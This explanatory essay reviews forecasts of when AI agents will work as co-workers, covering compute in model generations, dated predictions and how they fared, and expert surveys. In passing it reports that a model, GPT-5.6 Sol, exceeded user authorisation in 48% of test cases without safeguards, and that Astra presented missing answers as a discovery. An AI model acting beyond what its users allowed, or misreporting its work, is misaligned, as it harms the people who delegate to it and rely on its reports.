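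In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists. According to Prospect, the Mayo Clinic has since adopted more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than it did in 2016. This is a good reason not to assume that automating a task will eliminate the job. The example is less informative about agents, because those models mostly assist radiologists and none of them could have replaced one.

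Aschenbrenner's drop-in worker is the obvious reply to the argument from history that companies must reorganise to benefit from a new technology. Electricity required new factories, but companies already know how to take on a remote employee, so they would need to reorganise much less for such an agent.

The case studies partly support this reply. A more capable agent could have built and maintained the accountant's 401(k) program without an outside contractor, and it could search dozens of badly organised systems as thoroughly as a patient person would. More reliable agents would also reduce the backlog of work to check. But the conflict-check agent was ready within a week, and the firm abandoned it because people disagreed about who would handle the difficult cases. A better model would not have settled that disagreement or made the reviewers willing to work twice as fast. It might have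 made the reviewers unnecessary, but the company would then have needed someone else to take responsibility for the approvals.

I think Narayanan and Kapoor are right about most established companies, at least with today's agents, but the interviews don't show that change will take decades, because none of the 58 companies had a true drop-in worker to try. New companies also have no old processes to protect. The chief operating officer of one AI start-up spends 90% of the operating budget on tokens and 10% on people, and sees no need to hire for back-office work that agents can do. If companies like that take customers from older rivals, agents could spread quickly even if the older firms never reorganise. That is easier to imagine in software or marketing than in banking or hospital care, where a newcomer needs licences, capital and years of building trust before it can compete.

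## Forecasts counted in model generations

Some experts forecast the arrival of AI co-workers in model generations instead of years. They reason that a model's ability depends mostly on how much computing goes into training it, so the size of model needed for a co-worker should be easier to predict than the date someone will build it. Delays in raising money or building data centres would then postpone the model without changing the forecast.

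Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Forecasters usually describe its growth in orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a factor of 10, two are a factor of 100, and half of one is a factor of just over 3.

| Model | Release | Months since the previous whole number | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | – | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
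| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 8 | 5 × 10²¹ |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 15 | About 10²³ |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 34 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 29 | Probably less than GPT-4.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 13 | Nearly 10²⁷ |

The dates come from Thompson's *GPT-6* (2026), a running log of OpenAI's releases. Most of the compute figures come from Bhatia's *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale* (2026), an Italian translation of a *New York Times* article. The rounder figure for GPT-3 comes from Astral Codex Ten's *Sam Altman wants 7 trillion*.

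Training compute grew about 4,200-fold between GPT-2 and GPT-4, or roughly 65-fold per full generation. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts OpenAI's usual increase at about 100-fold. Abilities seemed to rise with compute. In June 2024 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, compared GPT-3 to a toddler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and expected "Ph.D. intelligence for specific tasks" within a couple of years, according to Digital Trends' *The Microsoft AI CEO just dropped a huge hint about GPT-5*. If one generation could bring that much progress, it was natural to ask how many more it would take to produce an AI that could work as a colleague.

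### Suleyman's forecast

That same month, the investor Seth Rosenberg asked Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and runs Microsoft's AI division, how far chatbots were from agents that could finish a whole task (*Mustafa Suleyman Interview Defining AI Intelligence*). Suleyman replied that models could already take actions, but that doing so consistently in unfamiliar settings would need "not one but two orders of magnitude" more training compute. He said that meant "not GPT-5 but more like GPT-6 scale models", in about two years.

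Suleyman reasoned that agents need more precision than models that only write text. When somebody asks a model for a poem, thousands of different answers would do. But to book a restaurant, the model has to check two calendars, find a time and a place with a free table, sign in and enter the card details. Each step is a command to software, and usually only one version of the command is right. Suleyman said that an agent that succeeds 80% of the time is unusable for consumers, who need about 99%.

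If a booking has six steps and the agent never repairs a mistake, raising the success rate from 80% to 99% means cutting the error rate per step about 22-fold. The agent would have to get each step right 99.8% of the time, up from 96.3%. Suleyman expected more compute to achieve this because every tenfold increase so far had made models more precise. Two more tenfold increases would be enough only if each one cut errors by a factor of between four and five, and Suleyman didn't say how fast errors had been falling.

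The forecast combines claims about compute, a model's name, a date and reliability, and these have fared differently.

**Compute.** In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said Astra was OpenAI's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. He declined to discuss the model's size or architecture. Bhatia estimates, in the best figure available, that training took almost 10²⁷ operations. That is about 45 times GPT-4's training compute, or 1.65 orders of magnitude more, and a little under half of the hundredfold increase that Suleyman thought necessary.

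The number of chips makes this estimate plausible. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* calculates that 3.7 million Nvidia Grace Blackwell GPUs could perform 5 × 10²⁸ operations in about 100 days. At the same efficiency, 100,000 of them would need about 74 days to perform 10²⁷ operations. Thompson estimates that the first stage of Astra's training ran from around January 2026 to around July, which is more than enough time.

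The next training run could easily pass Suleyman's mark. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there were plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for Astra's successor, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*. Running four times as many chips for the same length of time would bring training compute to about 180 times GPT-4's.

OpenAI did release a model called GPT-6, but the match with Suleyman's forecast is partly luck. Thompson quotes an August 2026 report in *The Information* that OpenAI had not yet decided whether to call Astra GPT-6 or give it a GPT-5 series name, such as GPT-5.7. Suleyman's use of the name also didn't fit OpenAI's past naming pattern, under which a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute would have been GPT-5, and GPT-6 would have needed 10,000 times GPT-4's compute. By that standard, Astra has about 1/200 of the compute needed for the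 name GPT-6.

Suleyman's forecast was most accurate about the date. OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations on September 3, 2026, two years and ten weeks after his remarks began to circulate. Agents that could take useful actions came sooner, with Operator and Claude Code in early 2025. He had allowed for this, saying that agents would work earlier in narrow settings where they had few options and mistakes did little harm.

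A firm thinking of delegating work to an agent needs it to be reliable, and Astra has not clearly met that standard. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that Brockman called the model a "generational leap". Brockman told Stratechery that computer use had "really crossed the threshold", because an agent that can operate any program through the screen no longer needs a special connection to each one. Yet Astra scored 72.6% on the computer-use test OSWorld 2.0, below even the 80% that Suleyman called unusable. It also led the results on a test Epoch AI based on its own employees' work, but met just 65% of the requirements.

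Both tests involve much longer work than booking a restaurant, and Astra may well manage five-minute errands 99% of the time. It also does extremely well in some unfamiliar settings, and OpenAI reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of new interactive puzzles. In another test, OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would go beyond what the user had authorised. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. An agent that stays within its limits is safer to delegate to, even if it doesn't always finish. But Suleyman's standard was consistent success in novel environments, and ordinary office software is evidently still harder for Astra than puzzles are.

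### How Suleyman revised the forecast

By December 2025, three-quarters of Suleyman's two years had passed. He told Bloomberg that Microsoft's agent for shopping and booking was still in "dev mode" and "doesn't always get it right". It could buy the wrong thing, though it asked for permission before each action. He expected it to work in six or 12 months, or 18 at worst, and thought it "highly likely" that people could buy their Christmas presents through an autonomous agent a year later.

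The new range ran from June 2026, when the original forecast was due, to June 2027. That was a delay of up to a year, which was reasonable given the state of the product. Suleyman didn't mention GPT-6 or orders of magnitude this time. The new forecast is easier to check than the old one because it was about one product and had an end date.

In the 2024 interview, Suleyman also predicted that before 2030 a system would be able to take an abstract goal, such as creating a new product, get the product designed, made and marketed, and earn perhaps a million dollars from it. That forecast is still open. Mollick's newsletter experiment tried a small version of this task and stopped before the first sale.

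### Adding up orders of magnitude

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, published in the same month as Suleyman's interview, uses a more elaborate method in which raw compute is only one of three parts.

The first step is to count physical compute. Aschenbrenner estimated that it had been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, and that by the end of 2027 the largest training runs would use two to three orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-4 did.

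The second is better algorithms. If researchers find a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the computing, the effect is the same as having ten times as many chips, so it counts as one order of magnitude of "effective compute". Aschenbrenner estimated that better algorithms add about another half an order of magnitude a year.

| Orders of magnitude | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
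|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 3.5 to 4 | 2 to 3 |
| Algorithms | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Effective compute | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, with a best guess of about 5 |

The two totals are similar, so Aschenbrenner expected a second jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

The third step, "unhobbling", covers changes that let a model use abilities it already has. A model that must answer at once, with no tools and no memory, is like a person doing long division without paper. Letting it reason first, run code and keep notes can greatly improve its work without making the model larger. Aschenbrenner did not express these gains as a single number, but his conclusion depended on them because he expected them to turn a chatbot into something like a colleague.

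The compute part of this forecast has held up well so far. Astra's increase of 1.65 orders of magnitude took three and a half years, or 0.47 a year, very close to the trend Aschenbrenner used. At that pace, the total would reach about 2.3 orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, near the lower end of the range.

The other two parts are much harder to check. Developers keep their algorithms secret, and it is often unclear which part an improvement belongs to. Epoch AI estimates that the techniques behind "reasoning models", which learn to work through a problem at length before answering, cut the pre-training needed for a given performance by a factor of roughly ten. That could count as one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress or as unhobbling, and a careless forecaster could count it as both. If the gain is included in effective compute, Astra has about 450 times as much as GPT-4, well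 past Suleyman's hundredfold mark.

Aschenbrenner expected some of the unhobbling to come from a very long context window, which would let a model absorb a company's background knowledge. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI would have said much the same two years ago, but that letting a model with a shorter context write notes to itself "goes unreasonably far". OpenAI's staff had also painstakingly written instructions to show models how the company does things, but found that a number of these had gone out of date and now made Astra perform worse.

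The weakest step in the method is comparing models to schoolchildren, because the comparison doesn't indicate which jobs a model can do. Astra can solve research-level mathematics problems, but when Epoch AI gave it an employee's work, it presented missing answers as a discovery. Five more orders of magnitude might fix that kind of mistake, but the calculation doesn't show that they would.

### Why generations became a poor unit

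The pattern broke with GPT-5. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was probably OpenAI's attempt at GPT-5. Six months later OpenAI gave that name to a better model, very likely trained with less compute.

The reason was a change in which stage of training benefited most from computing. Developers had been spending about 100 times as much on pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, as on the post-training that follows. In Epoch AI's illustration, GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new reasoning techniques, a model could match it with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. OpenAI was also under pressure from Anthropic's stronger programming models, and improving a smaller model was faster than starting another very large training run.

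Another hundredfold increase in training compute would also have required more chips than OpenAI had. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that training GPT-4 took around 25,000 older chips for 90 to 100 days. Using 100 times as much compute over the same period would have taken some 800,000 newer chips, even though each was about three times as good. OpenAI had perhaps 500,000 chips in total, and it needed many of them to serve customers and run experiments.

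Developers could not keep scaling up reinforcement learning for long without substantially increasing total training compute. Epoch AI cites an estimate that they could scale up this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, if it started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would use as much compute as pre-training within eight months. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use much more compute than GPT-5, which it did.

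Even the amount of compute is becoming harder to define. Developers can use a large model to produce training examples for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the larger model's training should count towards the smaller one's total. Axios reports that other models played a significant role in supervising Astra's training, which raises the same problem. Training compute also excludes the compute a model uses for extended reasoning on a customer's task.

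Version names are a marketing choice, so Astral Codex Ten told readers to ignore its cost estimates if OpenAI used the name "GPT-6" for less than a full generation. A new whole number can bring only a small gain in capability. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 162. Two months later, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, though its version number had changed only after the decimal point. *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found no gain over Sol on Artificial Analysis' general index and a two-point gain on programming agents, where Astra used a third as many tokens.

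The comparison is slightly unfair to Astra because Sol was only eight weeks old. OpenAI released six models between GPT-5 and Astra, so customers had already received most of the generation's progress. One of those models, GPT-5.5, was what Brockman called "a new base", with fresh pre-training and about two years of research behind it, although its name suggested an advance of only half a generation.

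Forecasters also have to decide whether a generation begins when a model exists or when customers can use it. GPT-4 came out seven months after it finished training in August 2022, while the gap for GPT-5.5 was about a month. An internal version of Astra was solving open mathematics problems by the start of August 2026, and OpenAI then slowed Astra's release for more safety testing. Now that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far stronger than their public ones, the next generation may already exist inside a company that has no plan to sell it.

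Executives have still counted their forecasts in model generations. Sam Altman said in February 2025 that GPT-5 and GPT-6 would be discovering new science, including new algorithms. Astra's work in mathematics supports this, although Altman was describing research rather than office work. Brockman said of the threshold for AGI that "maybe it was the previous model, maybe it's Astra, maybe it's the next model". Those three models could fit into four months if every release counts, since releases come about every eight weeks, or span more than two years if only whole-number versions count.

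### What "two generations" means in years

Suppose an expert says today that a true AI co-worker is two generations beyond GPT-6 Astra. If a generation means a new whole number, the co-worker would be GPT-8, and its arrival date would depend on how often OpenAI moves to a new number. The last interval was 13 months, and the average since GPT-2 has been 23 months.

If a generation means a rise in training compute, then

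**years = log(total increase) / log(growth per year)**

Epoch AI found in 2025 that the largest training runs were growing fivefold a year. OpenAI's pace was closer to threefold a year from GPT-4 to Astra.

| Meaning of "two generations" | Increase over Astra | Faster pace | Slower pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two whole version numbers | Any | November 2028 | June 2030 |
| Two tenfold rises | 100 times | July 2029 | November 2030 |
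| Two hundredfold rises | 10,000 times | May 2032 | January 2035 |

The same three words can therefore mean 2028 or 2035, and even the later dates may be too early. A model with 10,000 times Astra's compute would need 10³¹ operations. Epoch AI's hypothetical cluster of 3.7 million GPUs, roughly equal to all the AI chips in use worldwide when Epoch made the calculation, would take more than 50 years to perform them. Mantell and Stewart estimate that the computing capacity added each quarter is growing about 2.5 times a year, which is slower than either pace in the table. Training runs can grow faster than the supply of chips only by taking a larger share of it, which leaves a smaller share for serving paying customers.

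Suleyman still forecasts in orders of magnitude. At Microsoft's 2026 developer conference, he said that "intelligence is now a function of compute" and expected three more orders of magnitude in the coming years. At the two rates in the table, that would take a little over four years or a little over six.

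## Forecasts given as dates, and how they have fared

Anyone can check a dated forecast once the date arrives, if the forecaster said clearly what would exist by then. Several of the best-known forecasts of AI co-workers were for 2025, 2026 or 2027, so some are already due. Mustafa Suleyman forecast consistent agents within about two years, and also gave the forecast in model generations. It came due in June 2026, with mixed results. The table lists the other forecasts and their status in early December 2026.

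| Who and when | What they predicted | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | A drop-in remote worker | Around 2027 | Open |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | The first agents may "join the workforce" and change companies' output | 2025 | Agents went on sale, but with little visible effect on output that year |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | Somebody will "probably" develop AGI | Before January 2029 | Open, with no agreed test |
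| Dario Amodei, January 2025 | Virtual collaborators | 2025 | On time for programmers, a few weeks late for office workers |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | June to September 2025 | At least a year late at Anthropic |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "Powerful AI", or a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Open, but nearly due |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Agents that impress people but often stumble | Mid-2025 | Right |
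| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | A cheap remote worker on sale | July 2027 | Open |
| Ege Erdil, April 2025 | AI that can fully replace a remote worker | About 2045 | Open |
| Dwarkesh Patel, June 2025 | AI that learns on the job as easily as a person does | 2032 | Open |
| Andrej Karpathy, October 2025 | Agents that work as an employee would | About ten years | Open |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | An automated research intern | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
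| OpenAI, October 2025 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Open |

Few of these forecasters said whether they meant capability, release or adoption, and the score often depends on which.

### What was due in 2025

VentureBeat (2025) quotes Altman as writing that in 2025 "we may see" the first agents join the workforce and "materially change the output of companies". He was right about the release of agents, since Operator, Claude Code and Codex were all on sale by May. He was only just right about their capability, since *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) puts the turning point at Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late November 2025. Over the following month, tens of thousands of programmers began to report that they could leave Claude to do substantial projects on its own.

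Altman was too early about adoption, although his forecast can't be proved wrong because he wrote "may". Around the end of 2025, only 18% of US firms were using AI of any kind, and a year later the evidence that agents have changed firms' output is still weak.

Amodei also predicted virtual collaborators for 2025, according to The Decoder. Claude Code arrived on time by his modest description, which was an assistant that writes and tests code and checks in now and then. Claude Cowork, the version for other office work, followed in January 2026. TIME reported that Amodei made a stronger prediction at a dinner in Davos, of collaborators that operate "a lot like a co-worker", but that phrase is too vague to score.

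He was more precise in March 2025, when he said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. He didn't say whose code, but the obvious place to check is his own company, where people had the best models and good reason to use them. Wiblin reports that Claude was writing 80% of Anthropic's code around the middle of 2026, and Anthropic told investors that the share was over 90% in September. The forecast was therefore at least a year late at Anthropic, and presumably later at companies that use AI less.

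*AI 2027* did better on 2025. It predicted that computer-using "personal assistants" would be able to order a burrito or add up a budget, but would struggle to attract users because they were unreliable. It expected specialised programming agents to do much better. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) judges both predictions to be about right. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, but Wiblin similarly reports that in October 2025 agents existed and nearly everyone found them too unreliable to use.

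### How far *AI 2027* is behind schedule

Lifland and Kokotajlo also checked the numerical predictions in *AI 2027*. For each one, they calculated a pace of progress, where 1 means as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 means half as fast.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
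| Month in which a leading developer was worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The programming score was the clearest miss. The best model scored 72% when the scenario came out, and the top score then rose 2.5 points in the time the scenario had predicted a rise of 13. Revenue grew slightly faster than predicted.

Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace in February 2026 and revised this to about 75% in July, after more data had come in. The result depends on the averaging method. Grouping the predictions by category gave 58% to 66%, while counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the lower figures.

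A critic quoted by Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and the construction of data centres. AI's speed-up of software research, a measure closer to real use, had made only 17% of the predicted progress. One of the scenario's authors replied that developers' revenue had since exceeded the scenario's forecast, which suggests that customers were finding real uses for the models. Both points are fair, but revenue doesn't show that AI can do a researcher's job.

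*AI 2027* came out in April 2025 and predicted that a cheap remote worker would go on sale 27 months later, in July 2027. At 75% of the predicted pace, the worker would arrive after 36 months, in roughly April 2028, and at 65%, in roughly September 2028. Either date would be about a year late, a small error for a forecast that many readers thought absurd.

*AI 2027* was never the team's central forecast, so a miss would be an even smaller error for them. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by one of the co-authors, explains that the team's medians (the dates by which they thought the event was as likely as not to have happened) were already later than 2027. It suggests reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". People who treat it as a prediction for 2027 are holding the team to a date that most of them thought was too early.

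### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's goals are unusual as forecasts because the company can work to make them come true. In October 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true AI researcher by March 2028 (Cawley, 2026, *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*). On September 6, 2026, the company said it had met the first goal.

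OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents were putting in 3.1 working days for every day worked by a human in the research organisation, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices. These numbers show that researchers find agents useful, but they don't measure the results of the agents' work.

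The results are more modest. Over the previous six months, a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents were finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They did well at checking on training runs but failed about three-quarters of complex programming tasks on the software that runs finished models.

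OpenAI's claim is reasonable by its own definition, because interns need help and "under human direction" allows any amount of it. The definition also sets no success rate, so a system that completed a three-day task once in ten attempts could qualify. An outsider would therefore have had trouble showing that OpenAI had missed the goal.

The 2028 goal, a system that could set its own research questions (Fortune, 2026), is harder. OpenAI's data suggest that agents are still far from it, since high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what they write for the company's researchers. People set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

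### The forecasts that are still open

Anthropic's forecast is the next to reach its date. In March 2025 the company told the US government that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. In the essay that Anthropic cited, Amodei had written more cautiously that such a system could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that it could be one to two years away, or considerably further.

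Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* was sceptical of Anthropic's date, and the performance of public models gives that view some support. The best of them solve research-level mathematics problems, but in Epoch AI's November tests none met the standard of an ordinary employee. Developers have stronger unreleased models, so the capability could exist before outsiders can confirm it. On the public evidence, early 2027 looks too soon for "most disciplines".

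Aschenbrenner's forecast of a drop-in remote worker, which should be able to spend weeks on a project, has another year to run. On software tasks with clear instructions, the best models can now finish about a week's work half the time. They do much worse when the instructions are messy. Wiblin describes AA-Briefcase, a test from the summer of 2026 that gives models a month of work in fields such as product management, with thousands of untidy files and stakeholders who want different things. The leading model completed every part of a task about 3% of the time. That standard is strict, but a manager who hired someone for the month would probably want most of the work done.

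Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the most quoted of the slower forecasts. In October 2025 he said this would be the decade of agents rather than the year of agents, because current agents were "slop" and would take about ten years to fix. Two months later, after trying the new programming agents, he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer" and compared the agents to a powerful alien tool.

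Wiblin treats this as a complete reversal. Karpathy did completely reverse his judgement of the tools, but he may not have withdrawn the date. In October he was discussing when an agent could replace an employee or intern, someone who remembers what you told them and can use any program on the computer, whereas in December he was describing how programming had changed. Both statements would be true if agents transformed programming in 2026 and became good general employees in 2035.

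Erdil, who had helped to run Epoch AI and was launching a company called Mechanize, gave the latest date in the table. He said AI would be able to fully replace a remote worker in around 2045. That was a demanding target because AI would have to do every part of the job, so his forecast could still be right even if agents did most of the work of most remote staff long before then.

Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, chose a target closer to what an employer means by a colleague. In June 2025 he put even odds on AI learning on the job as easily as a person, in any kind of office work, by 2032. He also put even odds on AI handling a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for missing receipts, by 2028. The tax forecast is worth watching because anyone who runs a small business will be able to tell whether it has come true.

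### What larger groups expected

Individuals who publish forecasts may be unusually confident, so it helps to know what larger groups think. The biggest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Katja Grace and colleagues, questioned 2,778 researchers in late 2023, all of whom had published at leading AI conferences. It is now mainly of historical interest, but it is still the best demonstration of how much the wording of a question affects the forecasts people give.

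| Group | Event | Forecast | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,778 AI researchers | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 | Late 2023 |
| The same survey | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 | Late 2023 |
| More than 300 experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel | "Rapid" AI progress by 2030 | About 23% | 2025 |
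| Forecasters on the website Metaculus | A general AI that passes four set tests | 50% by 2031, later moved to about 2033 | End of 2024 and end of 2025 |

The two answers from the AI researchers are 69 years apart, although the events are nearly the same. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too, because occupations consist of tasks. The second date should therefore hardly be later than the first. Slow adoption doesn't explain the gap, because Grace and colleagues told both groups to consider only what would be feasible, not whether anyone would use it.

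Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent had to confront the conflict between the answers. Those asked about occupations had just considered particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and named one they expected machines to take over last. That probably made them think of obstacles that the word "task" doesn't bring to mind. People may picture a nurse when they hear "every occupation" but a long list of small jobs for a computer when they hear "every task."

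The dates also change considerably over time. A year earlier, the same survey's forecasts were 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations, so they moved 13 and 48 years closer between the two surveys, a period in which ChatGPT came out. Shifts this large suggest that most respondents did not base their answers on a detailed model.

The researchers' forecasts were more useful when Grace and colleagues asked about specific achievements. They gave AI at least even odds of being able to build a payment-processing website from scratch without help by 2028, and at least even odds of being able to download and fine-tune a language model without help by then. These forecasts now look slightly cautious, because either task would take a skilled programmer a working week at most, and the best models can complete tasks of that length about half the time.

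The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, repeatedly surveys the same panel, which includes computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people who work in the AI industry. It described three futures for 2030 and asked panellists to predict how the panel would vote on which had come closest to the truth. In the "rapid" future, AI outperforms any human software engineer and finishes years of research in days or weeks. In the "slow" one, AI remains a helpful assistant. On average, the experts expected 23% of the votes to go to the rapid future and 28% to the slow one.

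The 23% figure also depends on how people would vote in an ambiguous year, so it is not exactly the probability of rapid progress. The panel's forecast of adoption is easier to interpret. The median expert thought that generative AI would assist with about 18% of US working hours in 2030, compared with about 4% in late 2024. These figures count any assistance, so firms would delegate fewer hours than that to agents.

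Metaculus combines forecasts that anyone can submit. In 2020 its users thought general AI was about 50 years away, and by the end of 2024 their median date was 2031. The date slipped by about two years during 2025, when many people were disappointed with progress. To count as general AI, a single system has to pass a long conversational test, do well in academic and programming exams, and assemble a complicated model car from its instructions. The model car requirement makes this a poor forecast of office work, because an agent could be excellent at accounting without being able to control a robot arm.

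All of these answers came before the evidence that moved individual forecasters in 2026.

### How forecasters changed their minds

Forecast dates moved later during 2025, then sharply earlier in 2026. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, cut his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. His probability for the start of 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%.

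He had thought a large increase in reinforcement learning might give models an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. He therefore expected steady progress, with the horizon doubling about every 170 days. At that rate, in about four years models would complete month-long tasks 80% of the time. He thought automating research engineering would probably take around two more years, and automating the rest of AI research between three months and a year and a half after that. For all this to happen by 2029, some steps would have to go much faster than he expected.

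Progress has since been faster than Greenblatt predicted on the part of the forecast that outsiders can check. The trend implied a two-week horizon at the start of 2028, and so a one-week horizon in about July 2027. The best models reached one week by November 2026, about eight months early, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he also corrected himself, writing that models' horizons on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check now seemed to be about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, rather than the roughly four times he had expected. The reasons he gave for lowering his forecast to 15% have weakened, though it could still prove well judged, since the event may not happen by 2029.

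The AI Futures Project, the group that published *AI 2027*, revises its dates every few months.

| Forecast made in | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Full automation of coding | 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2030s (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | May to November 2027, depending on the author |

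According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's date for the automated coder moved forward by more than a year in about three months, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. The dates barely changed in August. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead explained that they were relying less on METR's time horizons because nobody knew what horizon would amount to full automation of coding. They preferred instead to estimate how much AI was speeding up programmers and extend that trend.

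Less than three months later, METR published its study of AI research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the study estimated progress to be about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Greenblatt had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year.

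The AI Futures Project was surprised too. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold acceleration from AI. Even Kokotajlo's model, the project's most aggressive, had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. The result also put the world five months ahead of *AI 2027* on the same kind of measure where critics had found the scenario furthest behind. Either AI's contribution grew very quickly during 2026 or some of the estimates are badly wrong.

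The authors then tried several ways of predicting when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in models' research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI carries out | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that employees report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of their own model that match METR's acceleration | February 2027 |

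These methods agree quite closely, but they aren't independent, because most extend Anthropic's own data or METR's reading of it. METR had to redact much of what it relied on. The authors published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that their modelling might contain errors. A mistake in the estimate of current acceleration would affect several of the dates.

Other forecasters have also brought their dates forward. In January 2026, Wiblin thought that fully automated AI research was imaginable in 2028 and plausible by 2029 or 2030. By July he had moved these dates about a year earlier, though he still saw a real chance that it would take until the mid-2030s. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that after METR's study Patel expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 2030, two years before the date he had once given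 for AI that merely learns on the job like a person. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics who had not changed their minds.

### An AI researcher is a different target from a co-worker

Much of this recent movement concerns AI research, so readers can't simply treat the dates as forecasts for office work. The AI Futures Project defines its milestones by what a company would choose if it had to give up either human workers or AI. An automated coder exists when a leading developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A superhuman AI researcher exists when a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. A company could reach either point and still find its human staff well worth paying, because in practice it can keep both the staff and the AI.

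The setting is also unusually favourable to AI. A system that does research at Anthropic, the company that built it, works mostly in software, with colleagues who understand its weaknesses and can retrain it. Many experiments return a number that shows whether an idea worked. An agent at a property developer has to learn from staff who have never written down how they do things, deal with suppliers who may not want to talk to it, and work where nobody will train a new model if it does badly.

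The ordinary job is easier in another way, because it doesn't require original ideas. A firm could have a very good AI accounts clerk before any AI can choose a promising research direction. So AI co-workers could arrive at different times in different occupations, and we can't work out the order from a forecast date for AI researchers.

Lifland and colleagues also forecast an AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which could automate all white-collar work. They give it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, depending on the author. A co-worker only has to be as good as an ordinary employee, so models should be capable of that job by the time such an AI arrives, if not earlier.

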